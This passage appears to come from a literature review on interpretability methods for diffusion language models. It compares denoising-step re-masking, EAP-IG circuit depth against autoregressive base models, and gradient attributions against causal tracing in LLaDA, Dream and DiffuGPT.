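Lu tested the importance of different denoising steps by re-masking 20% of the tokens at a given step and letting LLaDA-8B-Base finish. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point after re-masking at the start and by 10 to 11 points after re-masking between steps 15 and 18 of 32. This experiment is closer to the denoising-stage setting than anything in Aswal and Hudelot's grid, because it disturbs a stage and measures the final result.

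When Lu masked tokens, the total loss peaked in the middle steps, where the masked tokens accounted for 10.92 of the 10.96 points. At step 2, the total loss was only 3.13 points, but 2.96 of them came from other tokens. Masking therefore affected the rest of the reply most in the early steps, which is consistent with what Yao and colleagues found about early steps. The two experiments are quite different, though, because Lu disturbed the reply and Yao and colleagues disturbed the prompt.

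### Attributions and interventions on the same model

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) applied gradients along a path to diffusion language models before Aswal and Hudelot did. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, they used EAP-IG, a method for finding circuits, on Dream-7B and DiffuLLaMA-7B, and compared each with the autoregressive model its developers started from. Their clean and corrupted prompts had masks in the same positions and differed only in the visible text, which avoids the problem of an unfamiliar, completely masked prompt.

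They calculated the average depth of the 1,000 highest-scoring connections, using 500 examples that both models in a pair had solved.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | DiffuLLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 17.5 | 20.4 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater than | 18.7 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 16.5 | 4.8 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | 13.7 | 3.8 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

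The diffusion models had much shallower averages on the last two tasks, where the answer has to fit constraints from the whole sequence. Because EAP-IG scores connections between components, this average doesn't have the built-in decline that affects prompt positions in Aswal and Hudelot's grid. Kong and colleagues also disabled some of the components they found and report that the results support the components' importance. But they combined the denoising steps, so their results don't show at which steps these components matter.

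Park and Jo come closest to testing gradient-based attributions against causal tracing on the same diffusion models. They multiplied the output of each feed-forward network by its gradient, which equals one-step Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline. At the last token of the subject, the layer ranking from these scores correlated with the causal-tracing ranking at 0.90 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. Disabling the networks gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98. This is good evidence that gradients can locate the layers that matter for recalling a fact. But Park and Jo averaged absolute scores over many facts and combined them in groups of ten layers, so the correlations don't show that any one prompt token's score is accurate. The test also covers only one state of the reply.

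They also ran causal tracing on DiffuGPT-M, the base model in Aswal and Hudelot's experiments. The early feed-forward effect was strongest at the first token of the subject, rather than the last as in the other models. Editing the model's stored facts worked best in layers 6 to 9. This range includes the average depth of 7 from the word-sense experiment, but the tasks and measures differ too much for the overlap to confirm the word-sense result.

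No study seems to have run both Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients and causal tracing over denoising steps on the same model and task. As of early December 2026, no one else seems to have published an application or critique of Aswal and Hudelot's method.
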